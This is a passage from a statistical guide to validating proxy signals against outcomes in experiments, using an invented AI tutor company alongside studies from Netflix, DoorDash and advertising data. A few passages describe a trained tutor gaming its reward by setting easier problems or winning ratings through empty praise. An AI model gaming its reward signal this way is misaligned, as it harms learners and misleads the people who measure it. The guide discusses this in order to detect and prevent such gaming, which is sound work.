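Provenzano then checked whether real data resemble the example. In his archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidates, the signals whose sampling errors correlated most with the outcome's also tended to have the highest split-half agreement with the outcome (a rank correlation of 0.65). The shared error therefore carried information about which signals were good. This evidence is weaker than 69 independent candidates would provide, because 55 of them are averages of the same 14 measures. For those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to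 0.90.

Nobody knows the true ranking in a real archive, so he simulated archives that resembled his own but had a known ranking. He measured *pair accuracy*, the probability of putting two candidates in the right order, and the share of the true top five that each method found:

| Method | Pair accuracy | True top five found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.817 | 67% |
| Mild: correct only for noise in the signal | 0.854 | 52% |
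| Aggressive: subtract all the shared error, then rescale | 0.643 | 21% |

The two columns come from slightly different versions of the simulation. Guessing would give a pair accuracy of 0.5. The mild correction was best for ordering the whole list, but making no correction was best for finding the top five, which matters more to a company that wants one good signal. A random-effects model, a relative of the hierarchical model, estimated the true correlations almost without bias but found only 35% of the top five.

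When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method's pair accuracy fell to 0.602, behind all but one of the corrections. This confirms that the uncorrected method's advantage came from information in the shared error. The advantage also depends on a noisy outcome. At his outcome's reliability of about 0.1, subtracting the shared error did not help even with 1,000 experiments. At a reliability of 0.6, one of the stronger corrections overtook the uncorrected method at 262 experiments.

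### When correction is right for ranking too

All of this assumes that the shared error favours the better signals, but it may favour the worse ones. On a platform with many trade-offs like the one between clicks and purchases in the clickbait example, the signals that correlate most with the outcome across people could be the ones whose treatment effects agree least with the effects on the outcome.

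Suppose the error covariance is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. The observed covariances are then 1.4 and 2.4, so the uncorrected method ranks B above A, even though B is the worse signal. Running more experiments of the same size would not correct the mistake. Provenzano agrees that in this situation removing the shared error is right for ranking as well as estimation.

The tutor company is probably closer to the clickbait case. Students who give high ratings tend to do well on the test, so the rating and the outcome share a large error. But the company has deliberately included arms that raise ratings through empty praise, and training may produce more changes of that kind. Without a correction, the correlation from the shared error would make the rating look like a better proxy than it is.

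The company also can't easily check which case it is in, because a rank correlation across three signals means very little. It could instead rank the signals with and without the correction. If the same signal comes first both times, the choice of method doesn't matter. If not, the company doesn't yet have enough experiments to choose on this basis, and should look closely at the arms where the two rankings disagree.

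### Scoring signals by decisions

A company can also judge a signal by how often it would lead to the same decision as the outcome. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, did this for tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, with 1,098 arms. The outcome was a measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over 63 days. The signal was a forecast of that average from the first 14 days, using a linear regression fitted to other data. The researchers assumed that Netflix would launch any arm with a significantly positive effect.

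The two sets of decisions agreed about 95% of the time. The signal's *precision* was 79%, meaning that the 63-day result supported 79% of the launches it recommended. Its *recall* was 65%, meaning that it recommended 65% of the launches that the 63-day result supported. Together these percentages imply roughly the following numbers of arms:

| | 63-day result: launch | 63-day result: don't launch |
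|---|---|---|
| Signal: launch | 68 | 18 |
| Signal: don't launch | 37 | 975 |

The 63-day results justified launching only about 105 of the 1,098 arms. Never launching anything would therefore have matched the 63-day decision about 90% of the time, so 95% agreement is far less impressive than it sounds. Precision and recall are more informative because they exclude the 975 arms that would not be launched under either measure.

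The signal never recommended an arm that was significantly harmful over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that a recall of 65% is tolerable. Netflix would need about 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5 times as many experiments to find the same number of improvements, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This argument assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones.

However, the first 14 days are part of the 63, and both decisions used the same members, so some agreement was built in. None of the tutor company's signals is part of the later test, so the company should expect lower figures.

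The preprint *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) has an extreme example of uninformative agreement between a signal and the outcome. It randomly divides public data from an advertising trial into 50 simulated experiments. The outcome, conversions, rose in all 50, so launching was the right decision every time. One signal agreed with the outcome on 100% of decisions, even though the effects on the two were slightly negatively correlated (about −0.16). All 50 experiments tested the same treatment, so they can't show whether a signal separates good changes from bad ones.

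The company should therefore report each signal's agreement alongside the scores that "always launch" and "never launch" would have achieved. It should also consider the size of the mistakes, because missing a version that adds 5 test points is worse than missing one that adds 0.2. One way is to add up the effects on the outcome of every version the company would have launched using the signal, counting zero for the rest. Averaging over only the launched versions can favour a different signal, because one that leads to just one excellent launch a year would have a very high average.

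### Measuring decisions and payoffs on different people

A signal's *payoff* is how much the versions a company would launch based on that signal change the outcome. The company will overestimate the payoff if it measures it on the same people whose signal data led to the launch.

Suppose that a new tutor has no effect on anything, but chance gives its arm unusually able students. Their high ratings persuade the company to launch, and their test scores then make the decision look wise. If the sampling errors have correlation c, the average false gain among launches at the usual 5% threshold is

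2.34 × c × (standard error of the effect on the outcome).

If c = 0.4 and the standard error is 0.9 points, a tutor that has no effect but passes on ratings will appear to raise test scores by about 0.8 points.

Splitting each arm in half also solves this problem. The company decides on the launch using the ratings from one half and measures the payoff using the test scores from the other. Provenzano calculated that if every true effect in his archive were zero, the typical signal would show a false payoff of 0.83 standard errors when the ratings and test scores came from the same customers, and practically zero when they came from different ones.

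He also measured the consequences in the real data by repeatedly dividing the archive at random into two sets of experiments. He scored the candidates by their uncorrected correlation with the outcome in one set and calculated their payoffs in the other. The rank correlation between scores and payoffs averaged 0.562 when the decision and the payoff came from the same customers and 0.249 when they came from different customers, so more than half of the ranking's apparent success came from chance variation shared by the decision and the payoff.

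The separate-customer version also provides a check on his simulations, which had predicted roughly the same order of methods. The most aggressive correction scored 0.124, half as much as no correction, but no single difference between methods was statistically significant. A few experiments with large effects dominate the archive, so for the typical candidate it is equivalent to only about ten equally informative experiments. His results are a good reason to test a correction before relying on it, but they don't show that companies in general should avoid correcting.

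### Sensitivity and direction

A signal can fail because it rarely moves enough to detect, or because it moves when the outcome doesn't. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, and found that measures with less of one fault tended to have more of the other. They defined *sensitivity* as the share of experiments in which a measure showed a statistically significant effect. They measured direction by the correlation between short-run effects on the measure and effects on daily active users in the last week of each 30-day experiment.

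More sensitive measures tended to have worse direction. The early value of daily active users had the best direction and the lowest sensitivity. A measure close to the change, such as clicks on a newly redesigned page, moves easily, but often for reasons that have little to do with whether people come back.

A candidate is *Pareto optimal* if no other candidate does better on either sensitivity or correlation without doing worse on the other. Zito and colleagues searched weighted averages of the original measures for Pareto optimal signals. Their best method divided sensitivity into 14 bands and found the weights with the highest correlation in each. People then choose from the resulting short list according to what the signal is for.

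In more than 500 later experiments, the chosen signal was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early value of the outcome. When the long-run effect was significant, the signal detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early outcome, and never showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Other analyses found reversals in fewer than 1% of experiments, but that figure has the same weakness as the Netflix agreement rate, because experiments with no detectable long-run effect count as successes.

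Some measures were correlated with the outcome but too narrow for the final signal. The team built these into the recommendation system's machine learning and reports that several of the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a validated signal as a reward, but the paper gives no figures for the improvements.

### Why the best signal depends on the size of the experiment

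The right balance between sensitivity and direction depends on how many people the experiment will include. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a signal's quality as its trial-level correlation times the square root of its reliability. Only the reliability rises with the number of people.

Take an invented comparison between two of the tutor's signals. Next-problem success has a trial-level correlation of 0.8 with the later test, but each student contributes only one success or failure, so it is noisy: with n students per arm, its reliability is n / (n + 312). The judge score has a correlation of only 0.6 but is much steadier, with a reliability of n / (n + 50). Their quality is then:

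| Students per arm | Next-problem success | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 250 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

With fewer than about 290 students per arm, the company would do better to use the judge score, even though true effects on that score agree less well with true effects on the test.

Tripuraneni and colleagues used this idea to combine three measures, with different weights for experiments of different sizes. They tested the combination on held-out experiments from their archive of 307. To score it, they counted the experiments in which it and the outcome both showed significant effects in the same direction, subtracted those in which the significant effects were in opposite directions, and rescaled the result. The combination scored 0.67, against 0.61 for one with fixed weights, a small gain that may be partly due to chance.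 The scores of the three original measures differed much more. The most sensitive was significant in 37% of experiments but scored only 0.22, while the least sensitive was significant in 6% and scored 0.61.

When a signal is used as a reward, the relevant sample size is the number of examples in the training run. Meta's runs with the heart emoji used more than a million examples each. At that scale, much of the random noise in individual scores averages out, but errors of direction remain because training keeps pushing the model the same way. A company should therefore give more weight to direction when choosing a reward than when choosing a signal for judging small trials. In the table, that would favour next-problem success, provided that its correlation of 0.8 also holds for the changes that training makes.

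### Blending a signal with the outcome

After four weeks, the tutor company will have test scores as well as signals, but in a small trial the scores may be too noisy to decide anything alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

blend = a × (effect on signal) + (1 − a) × (effect on outcome)

The company launches a version if the blend is significantly above zero, and it chooses the weight a that gives the largest expected improvement in the outcome. For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

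(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ contains the variances and covariances of the true effects, Ω contains those of individual people's measurements, and n is the number of people per arm. Γ lists the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the outcome, and z is the significance threshold, such as 1.96. The Ω term penalises noisy measures. As n grows, the penalty disappears and all the weight moves to the outcome. A stricter threshold increases the penalty and moves weight back to the more precise signal.

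Chou applied the method to 15 tests at Netflix with 50 treatment arms, where the signal was clicks and the outcome was plays. Clicks showed a significant effect in about 60% of arms and plays in about 25%. The best weights were as follows:

| People per arm | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the median) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

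He estimated that with more than 2 million people, the blend would have brought larger gains in plays than either measure alone. Even with 25 million, clicks alone would still have beaten plays alone, which shows how noisy a valuable outcome can be.

His simulations also show that relying on a signal alone can produce more false positives as experiments get larger. Some changes affect the signal but not the outcome, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect those effects. With his settings and a trial-level correlation of 0.8, a rule based on the signal would launch about 28% of changes that have no effect on the outcome when each arm has 1,000 people, and about 45% when each has 20,000. A blend avoids most of this problem because it relies less on the signal as the experiment grows.

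The tutor company can't train on a blend, because the test scores arrive too late. But it can train several versions on different signals, run a trial, and use a blend to choose which version to release.

### Leaving out kinds of change and groups of users

A signal's average performance across past experiments can hide weaknesses that optimisation may then exploit. To look for them, the company can group the experiments by kind of change, leave out one kind at a time, fit the relation between signal and outcome on the others, and check how well it predicts the effects in the group left out.

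Suppose that the company has tested ten changes to explanations, ten to the difficulty of the problems and ten to the tutor's tone. The invented table shows how many of the ten left-out versions each signal classified correctly as raising or lowering test scores:

| Kind of change left out | Session rating | Judge score | Next-problem success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Difficulty | 8 | 7 | 3 |
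| Tone | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

Next-problem success has the best average, but a tutor trained on it could learn to set easier problems, which is where the signal fails. The judge score is a safer choice if the tutor controls the difficulty. If the company takes that control away, for example by having a fixed curriculum choose the problems, next-problem success becomes the best candidate. Knowing where a signal fails can therefore be more useful than knowing its average, because the company may be able to block that route. (A trial of the trained tutor still has to show whether it has found another.)

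With only ten versions of each kind, someone tossing a coin would classify seven or more correctly 17% of the time, so the company should test more versions of the kinds of change that training is likely to make.

Provenzano tried a similar test on the two product areas in his archive. When he ranked candidates on the smaller area and measured payoffs on the larger, the most aggressive corrections again did badly, but the order of the better methods changed. The reverse test had only 78 experiments for measuring payoffs and produced mostly noise. He concludes that a company shouldn't assume a signal validated in one area will work in another.

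Each group of users needs the same check, since a signal can rise overall while the students who most need help do worse. Amudala counts how often the effect on the signal within a group has the opposite sign to the overall effect on the outcome. This happened in 13% of cases in the advertising data and 68% in simulated experiments on a video service, even though the best signals led to the right overall decision in at least 97% of experiments on both. The video data came from only 7,176 users, so chance may explain many of the reversals. The measure also compares a group's signal with everyone's outcome, so if a change helped users overall but harmed one group, a correct fall in that group's signal would count as a failure.

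The tutor company should instead compare the signal with the test scores within each group, and look for groups where the two repeatedly move in opposite directions across experiments. A single reversal is weak evidence, because if the true effect in each of twelve groups is as large as its standard error, about two of the twelve estimates will have the wrong sign by chance.

### The inflated score of the winner

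The highest-scoring signal among many candidates is usually worse than its score suggests, because the score is probably partly luck. Suppose every candidate has a true trial-level correlation of 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. With three independent candidates, the highest estimate will be about 0.58 on average. With 69, it will be about 0.74, and the company will believe it has found an excellent signal when all 69 are equally mediocre. The inflation is smaller when candidates share components, as composite signals do, but it would be larger if the company tried hundreds of rubrics and kept the best.

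Provenzano's archive provides an example. He searched 2,497 combinations of measures and added 20 to his list, partly because they had high uncorrected correlations with the outcome. When he removed those 20, the uncorrected method's score in the separate-customer test fell from 0.249 to 0.191. His selection had apparently inflated that method's score.

The most reliable remedy is to score the winning signal again on experiments that weren't used to choose it, as Zito and colleagues did with six months of later experiments. A company with a small archive can use cross-validation, leaving out each part of the archive in turn, but it has to repeat the entire search each time, including the choice of rubrics and weights. If it picks the winner on the full archive and cross-validates only that signal, the left-out experiments have already influenced the choice, and the score will still be too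 high.

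## How many participants, experiments and measured outcomes are needed

A validation study can have too few participants to measure each treatment effect, too few experiments to show how effects on the signal relate to effects on the outcome, or too few participants with measured outcomes. Having more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a trial with a million students and two arms still gives only one pair of treatment effects, one on the signal and one on the outcome.

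### Participants per arm

The company first decides on the smallest effect that it would be sorry to miss, δ. The number of participants it needs in each of two equal arms is then

n per arm = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is δ. With these values, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7.

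Individual scores on the tutor company's later test have a standard deviation of 20 points. To detect a gain of 2 points, or 0.10 standard deviations, the company needs 15.7 / 0.10² ≈ 1,570 students per arm. To detect a gain of 1 point, it needs 15.7 / 0.05² ≈ 6,280 per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number of students needed. With the 1,000 students per arm in the first example, the company would have detected a true gain of 2 points only about 61% of the time.

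Detecting a change in the signal usually takes far fewer people than detecting a change in the outcome. If individual session ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star, about 390 students per arm are enough to detect a rise of 0.2 stars. But in a trial of that size, the company would have only a 29% chance of detecting a 2-point gain on the test. It would probably see a clear rise in ratings and no clear change in scores, and might reject a good signal. The trial should therefore be large enough to detect a change in the outcome.

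Two easy changes reduce the number of students needed. Adjusting for scores on an earlier test multiplies the number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two tests. If r = 0.7, the requirement falls from 1,570 students per arm to about 800. When several new versions share one control group, enlarging that group also reduces the total. Without the test adjustment, comparing eight new tutors with the current one in equal arms takes 9 × 1,570 ≈ 14,100 students. If the current tutor's arm is √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large as each of the others, the same precision takes about 11,500. The larger control group also reduces the error that all eight comparisons share.

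Randomising whole classes increases the number, because classmates resemble one another. The correction, called the *design effect*, is

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of students in a class and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 20 students per class and an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 2.9. The company then needs about 4,550 students per arm, or 228 classes. Doubling the class size to 40 would reduce that only to 192 classes, and no class size could bring it below 157. Recruiting more classes helps much more than recruiting more students in each.

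### Experiments for a trial-level correlation

When the company estimates a trial-level correlation, each experiment counts as one observation, however many students took part. The standard way to get a confidence interval for a correlation r from K experiments is Fisher's method. It converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back:

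z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(K − 3).

For an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% intervals are:

| Experiments | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With eight experiments, the company can't rule out that the signal is worthless. With 20, the trial-level R² could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.76. Estimating it to within about 0.05 takes roughly 400 experiments.

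These intervals describe the correlation between *estimated* effects, before any allowance for sampling error. Suppose the signal and the outcome have independent errors and reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.56, as in the earlier tutor example. An observed correlation of 0.5 from 100 experiments has an interval of 0.34 to 0.63. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation to 0.73 but widens the interval to 0.49 to 0.93. The full interval is wider still, because the company also has to estimate the reliabilities.

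If the number of students is fixed, the company has to choose between many small experiments and a few large ones. The next table divides 160,000 students in three ways, using the variances from the same tutor example and a true correlation of 0.7:

| Students per arm | Experiments | Standard error of the corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 320 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.15 |

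The choice makes little difference in this calculation, but it assumes independent errors and known reliabilities, and both assumptions matter most when experiments are small. The company also needs a different version of the tutor for each experiment, and it may not have 320 ideas worth testing. Eighty experiments with 1,000 students per arm therefore look like the best of the three options.

Combining several signals takes more experiments. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict the treatment effect on day 55 of an experiment at the delivery company DoorDash from its effects during the first 20 days. They fit a regression to the treatment effects in past experiments, which avoids assuming statistical surrogacy for individual users. They note that such a regression needs at least as many experiments as short-term days, and typically many more. They had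 data from 196 experiments and used only some of the 20 days to keep the estimates stable. They also fit the regression only to the past experiments most similar to the new one, which leaves fewer experiments to fit it to.

Noisier outcomes also require more experiments. In Provenzano's simulations, when the outcome's reliability was 0.95, subtracting the shared sampling error to estimate the slope ranked signals better than no correction with at least 50 experiments. At a reliability of 0.37, this required at least 1,000. He tried only a few archive sizes, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. The three published archives whose size he could verify hold between 123 and 307 experiments.

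### Experiments for comparing two signals

To choose between two signals, the company can count how often each has the same direction as the outcome. Suppose that the judge score is right in 80% of experiments and the session rating in 70%. Both signals come from the same experiments, so the comparison is paired:

| | Rating right | Rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score right | 62% | 18% |
| Judge score wrong | 8% | 12% |

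Experiments in which both signals are right or both are wrong can't show which is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the others, and asks whether the split between 18% and 8% is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. Write p for the share of experiments in which only the judge score is right and q for the share in which only the rating is. The number of experiments needed is about

K = (z₁√(p + q) + z₂√(p + q − (p − q)²))² / (p − q)².

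With p = 0.18 and q = 0.08, this gives about 200 experiments for 80% power. The company would expect only the judge score to be right in 36 of them and only the rating to be right in 16. If it analysed the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of experiments, it would need about 290 for each signal.

With 50 experiments, the expected split is only 9 to 4. Thirteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time, so the company would have no good reason to prefer the judge score.

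Even 200 experiments is an underestimate, because the calculation assumes that the company knows the true direction of the effect on the outcome in every experiment. With 1,000 students per arm and a reliability of 0.56, the estimated effect on the test has the wrong sign about 23% of the time. If those mistakes are unrelated to the signals, the observed gap between the signals shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 5, and the company needs roughly 700 experiments.

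A company with 20 or 30 experiments can therefore recognise a very bad signal, but it can rarely tell a good one from a slightly better one. It might as well choose between similar signals on other grounds, such as cost or how hard they are to game.

### Effective archive size

An archive can also contain less information than its size suggests, because a few experiments may determine the result. When a company fits an ordinary regression line to past effects, an experiment's influence on the slope depends on how far its effect on the signal lies from the average. Provenzano measures the resulting concentration with an *effective archive size*:

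n_eff = (Σ d_k²)² / Σ d_k⁴

Here d_k is the estimated effect on the signal in experiment k, minus the average effect across experiments. n_eff equals the number of experiments when all the effects are equally far from the average, and is close to 1 when one effect is much further from it than the rest.

Suppose that the tutor company tests eight versions. Seven of them change the session rating by between −0.1 and 0.1 stars, while one that praises every attempt raises it by 0.8:

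| Effect on rating | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from average (0.1) | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.7 |

The squared distances add up to 0.59 and the fourth powers to 0.243, so n_eff = 0.59² / 0.243 ≈ 1.4. The correlation across the eight versions would depend mostly on what happened to the students who received constant praise. The company still needs the constant-praise version because it might expose a bad signal, but it should report that version's result separately and calculate the correlation with and without it.

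In Provenzano's archive of 262 experiments, the effective size was 10.0 for the median signal and ranged from 2.4 to 36.4. For 88% of the signals, the most influential experiment was one of the same two. Removing both raised the median effective size to 22.6, even though the archive was then smaller. An experiment can be influential because its treatment had a large effect, or because it had few participants and its estimate was far off by chance. An unweighted regression doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

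The figure of ten indicates concentration, but the company shouldn't substitute it for K in Fisher's formula, because n_eff is about a third of the number of experiments even when effects follow a normal distribution. A more direct check is the *bootstrap*, in which the company repeatedly draws experiments from the archive at random, with replacement, and measures how much the answer varies. In Provenzano's archive, bootstrap standard errors were typically 1.81 times as large as those from the usual formula. That reduces the precision to what the formula would give for 262 / 1.81² ≈ 80 experiments.

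### Measuring the outcome for only some participants

Within a single trial, the company may have signals for every student but outcomes for only a few. It may be able to afford to test only one student in five, or many students may not have reached the test date yet. Suppose students join the trial evenly over eight weeks and take the test four weeks after joining. At the end of week five, only those who joined in the first week have taken it, which is again a fifth of the students who have joined by then.

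It could ignore the other four fifths and compare only the test scores it has. Two established methods also use the signals from the other four fifths.

The surrogate index, mentioned earlier, replaces every student's score with a prediction:

1. Among the tested students, fit a rule f(S, X) that predicts the test score from the signal S and facts recorded before the trial, X, without using the arm.
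2. Apply the rule to every student, tested or not.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the current tutor's arm from the average in the new tutor's arm.

The result estimates the effect on test scores if the rule has the right form and statistical surrogacy holds, meaning that students with the same signal and background do equally well on average in both arms. If the company fits the rule to last year's students, the estimate also requires *comparability*, meaning that the relation between signal and outcome is the same for those students as for the students in the trial. Hartog and colleagues note that surrogacy may fail when people continue to receive the treatment after the short-term measurement, as they do in many online experiments. It may therefore also fail for students who keep using the new tutor until the test.

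*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same predictions but corrects them with the measured outcomes. In the version that Chen recommends, the estimate is

D(Y, tested) + λ × [D(f, all) − D(f, tested)].

Each D is a difference between the two arms. D(Y, tested) is the difference in actual scores among tested students, while D(f, all) and D(f, tested) are the differences in predicted scores among all students and among tested students. The weight λ determines how much the predictions count, and λ = 0 ignores them. A computer can calculate the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise.

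For example, suppose that each arm has 5,000 students and that a random 1,000 of them take the test:

| | New tutor minus current tutor |
|---|---|
| Actual scores, tested students | +2.6 |
| Predicted scores, tested students | +1.4 |
| Predicted scores, all students | +1.0 |

The surrogate index gives 1.0 point. With λ = 1, prediction-powered inference gives 2.6 + (1.0 − 1.4) = 2.2 points. It subtracts 0.4 points because the tested students happened to have good signals, which made the new tutor look slightly better than it was. The predictions also missed 1.2 points of the gain measured in the tested students, and the surrogate index cannot account for that part.

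The correction works even if the predictions are bad, because when chance decides who takes the test, the predictions are equally bad on average for tested and untested students. The method therefore doesn't require surrogacy, but the students who take the test must be a random sample, large enough for the averages to be approximately normally distributed. The company must also predict each student's score without using that score. It can do this by dividing the students into five groups and predicting each group's scores with a rule fitted to the other four.

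### How many outcomes a signal can save

Chen's formula for the variance shows how many tests prediction-powered inference saves. If the company tests a share π of the students in each arm, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores within an arm is R, the method multiplies the number of tests needed by

1 − (1 − π)R².

To detect a 2-point gain while testing one student in five, the company needs:

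| R | Tests per arm | Students per arm |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 0.4 | 1,370 | 6,850 |
| 0.6 | 1,120 | 5,590 |
| 0.8 | 770 | 3,830 |

In the earlier example, session ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with test scores. At that level, adding more than 5,000 extra students per arm would avoid only 200 tests. Even with an unlimited number of extra students, the company would still need about 1,320 tests. A signal can replace many outcome measurements only if it predicts individual outcomes well.

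The surrogate index appears to reduce the variance far more. If the company already knew the prediction rule, the variance would be πR² times the variance from test scores alone, or about 3% of it when R = 0.4 and π = 0.2. By this formula, a signal that predicts the test less well gives a narrower interval, because the predictions vary less from student to student. The interval is narrow because the method assumes surrogacy, not because it uses more information about test scores. If that assumption is wrong, the interval will still be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

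### Chen's comparison of the two methods

Chen (September 2026) compared these methods and several others in simulations of eleven situations, with up to 2,000 artificial data sets for each. In the main situations, each experiment had 10,000 people and measured the outcome for 2,000 of them.

When surrogacy held, the typical error from measured outcomes alone was 2.9 times as large as the error from the surrogate index and 1.4 times as large as the error from prediction-powered inference. Chen also simulated a shop where customers join an experiment over four weeks and each have two weeks to buy something. After two and a half weeks, the surrogate index was already slightly more precise than the full set of purchases would be after six weeks. Prediction-powered inference saved only about half a week.

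Chen then let part of the treatment's effect bypass the signal. A method's *coverage* is the share of its 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect, so it should be 95%:

| Share of the effect that bypasses the signal | Coverage, surrogate index | Coverage, prediction-powered | Data sets flagged by the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% | 14% |
| 40% | 2% | 96% | 63% |

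The diagnostic in the last column checks whether the two methods' estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, either surrogacy has failed or the prediction rule is wrong. The diagnostic misses many violations that make the surrogate index unreliable. When between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the signal, coverage was below 90%, but the diagnostic flagged fewer than half of the data sets.

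A larger experiment doesn't remove this blind spot. With 100,000 people, it included violations from 3% to 16%. The diagnostic could detect smaller violations, but the surrogate index's intervals were also narrower, so a smaller bias could make them miss the true value. Chen also tried using the surrogate index only when the diagnostic found no problem, and the resulting intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time, whether 20% or 40% of the effect bypassed the signal.

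Sigerson and colleagues report the same difficulty on real platforms, where attempts to validate surrogates often have little power to detect failed assumptions because long experiments are scarce. Passing such a validation is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

### Email and advertising data

The email-marketing experiment published by Kevin Hillstrom, described earlier, shows how a small violation can have this effect. The signal was a visit to the shop's website, and the outcome was a purchase. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%, and the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%.

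The surrogate index assumes that visitors in both arms are equally likely to buy. About 6.15% of all visitors bought something, so a rise of 6.09 percentage points in visits predicts a rise of 0.0615 × 6.09 ≈ 0.37 points in purchases. The actual rise was 0.50 points. The difference came from extra purchases by people who would have visited anyway and by new visitors who were more likely than usual to buy.

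Chen hid the purchases of a random 80% of customers, applied each method, and repeated this 500 times. The surrogate index had the 24.9% bias reported earlier, and only 7.2% of its intervals contained the effect calculated from all the data. Prediction-powered inference had a bias of 1.6% and coverage of 97.2%, but it was only 1.03 times as precise as ignoring the visits. The signal contributed almost nothing once the method stopped assuming that surrogacy held. (The coverage figures count how often a method recovers the full-data estimate, which is itself subject to chance.)

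A much larger advertising experiment, with 14 million users, had the same structure. The surrogate index missed 49% of the effect, and the diagnostic detected this every time at full size. In random subsamples of 100,000 users, the index's coverage was 18% and the diagnostic flagged about 20% of the subsamples. It flagged more than half of the subsamples only when they contained about a million users.

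Prediction-powered inference failed in subsamples of the advertising data, where its coverage was 85% with 30,000 users and 90% with 10,000. Only 15% of users were in the control arm, Chen measured the outcome for a fifth of them, and about two in a thousand made a purchase. A subsample of 30,000 therefore contained roughly 30,000 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.002 ≈ 2 measured purchases in the control arm. An average based on two purchases doesn't follow a normal distribution, so the usual interval is unreliable. Before using the method, a company should count the outcome events in each arm, not just the people. Chen does not test any method designed for such rare events.

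Adding signals helps only if they capture the part of the effect that the first signal misses. In a simulation based on the advertising data, Chen added a second signal that carried half of the missing path. The bias fell from about 66% to 31.5%, which is still large, and the diagnostic flagged fewer than 6% of the data sets. It would help the tutor company to consider whether the new tutor could affect test scores without changing any of the company's signals, for instance by making students more willing to practise on paper.

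### When the first outcomes are not a random sample

In the advertising and email data, Chen hid the outcomes of randomly chosen people. A company that analyses its trial early has outcomes only for the people who joined first, whose results may differ from those of people who join later. For example, keen students may sign up in the first week, or the new tutor may help more near the exams.

Chen simulated both problems. When only the mix of people changed and the signal still predicted the outcome in the same way, estimates from measured outcomes alone were off by 47% in the worse case. The surrogate index was almost unbiased, and prediction-powered inference was off by 5%. But when the treatment's effect grew over the enrolment period without passing through the signal, every method tested was off by a third or more, and coverage for prediction-powered inference fell to 57%. In that case,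 an early analysis can describe only the people who joined early. If the company is testing a fifth of the students to save money, it can avoid this problem by drawing that fifth at random from the whole enrolment period.

### Estimating an effect and deciding on a launch

Chen recommends naming prediction-powered inference as the main analysis in advance, reporting the surrogate index alongside it, and treating the diagnostic only as a warning. This is sound advice for a company that wants to know how much a new tutor improves learning.

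The surrogate index can still be better for deciding which of many changes to launch. Chen simulated 200 small experiments with a valid signal and calculated each method's loss, meaning the gains it missed plus the harm it caused. Compared with using measured outcomes alone, the surrogate index reduced this loss by 52% and prediction-powered inference by 12%. Most of the helpful changes had effects too small to detect without a precise method. When the signal pointed the wrong way in 10% of the experiments, the surrogate index still had the smaller loss, but its harmful launches rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments.

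This result is less reassuring for the choice of a reward signal, because training would keep repeating an error of direction.

### One trial and no archive

The tutor company will begin without an archive, so its first trial has to be useful by itself.

A trial of two tutors with enough students can show whether the new one improved test scores, and by roughly how much. It can also show whether each signal moved in the same direction as test scores in this comparison. Under the company's plan, one trial is enough to reject the session rating if a version clearly raises ratings and clearly lowers test scores.

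Agreement tells the company much less. If a signal and the outcome both rise, the signal may be a good one, but a worthless signal would have the right direction half the time. Suppose that K independent experiments all agree, and that the company knows the outcome's true direction in each. The highest rate of disagreement that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/K).

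If the proxy and the measured outcome agree in every experiment, the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate of disagreement is 95% after one experiment and 31% after eight. To show that the rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 agreements in a row. Arms that share a control group are not fully independent, so each counts for somewhat less than a separate experiment.

The company also can't tell which of two signals is better when both were right. It could learn more from the first trial by including more versions. Splitting 12,000 students among eight versions and a control group would give imprecise estimates of small effects, but it would give eight chances to catch a signal that predicts the wrong direction of effect.

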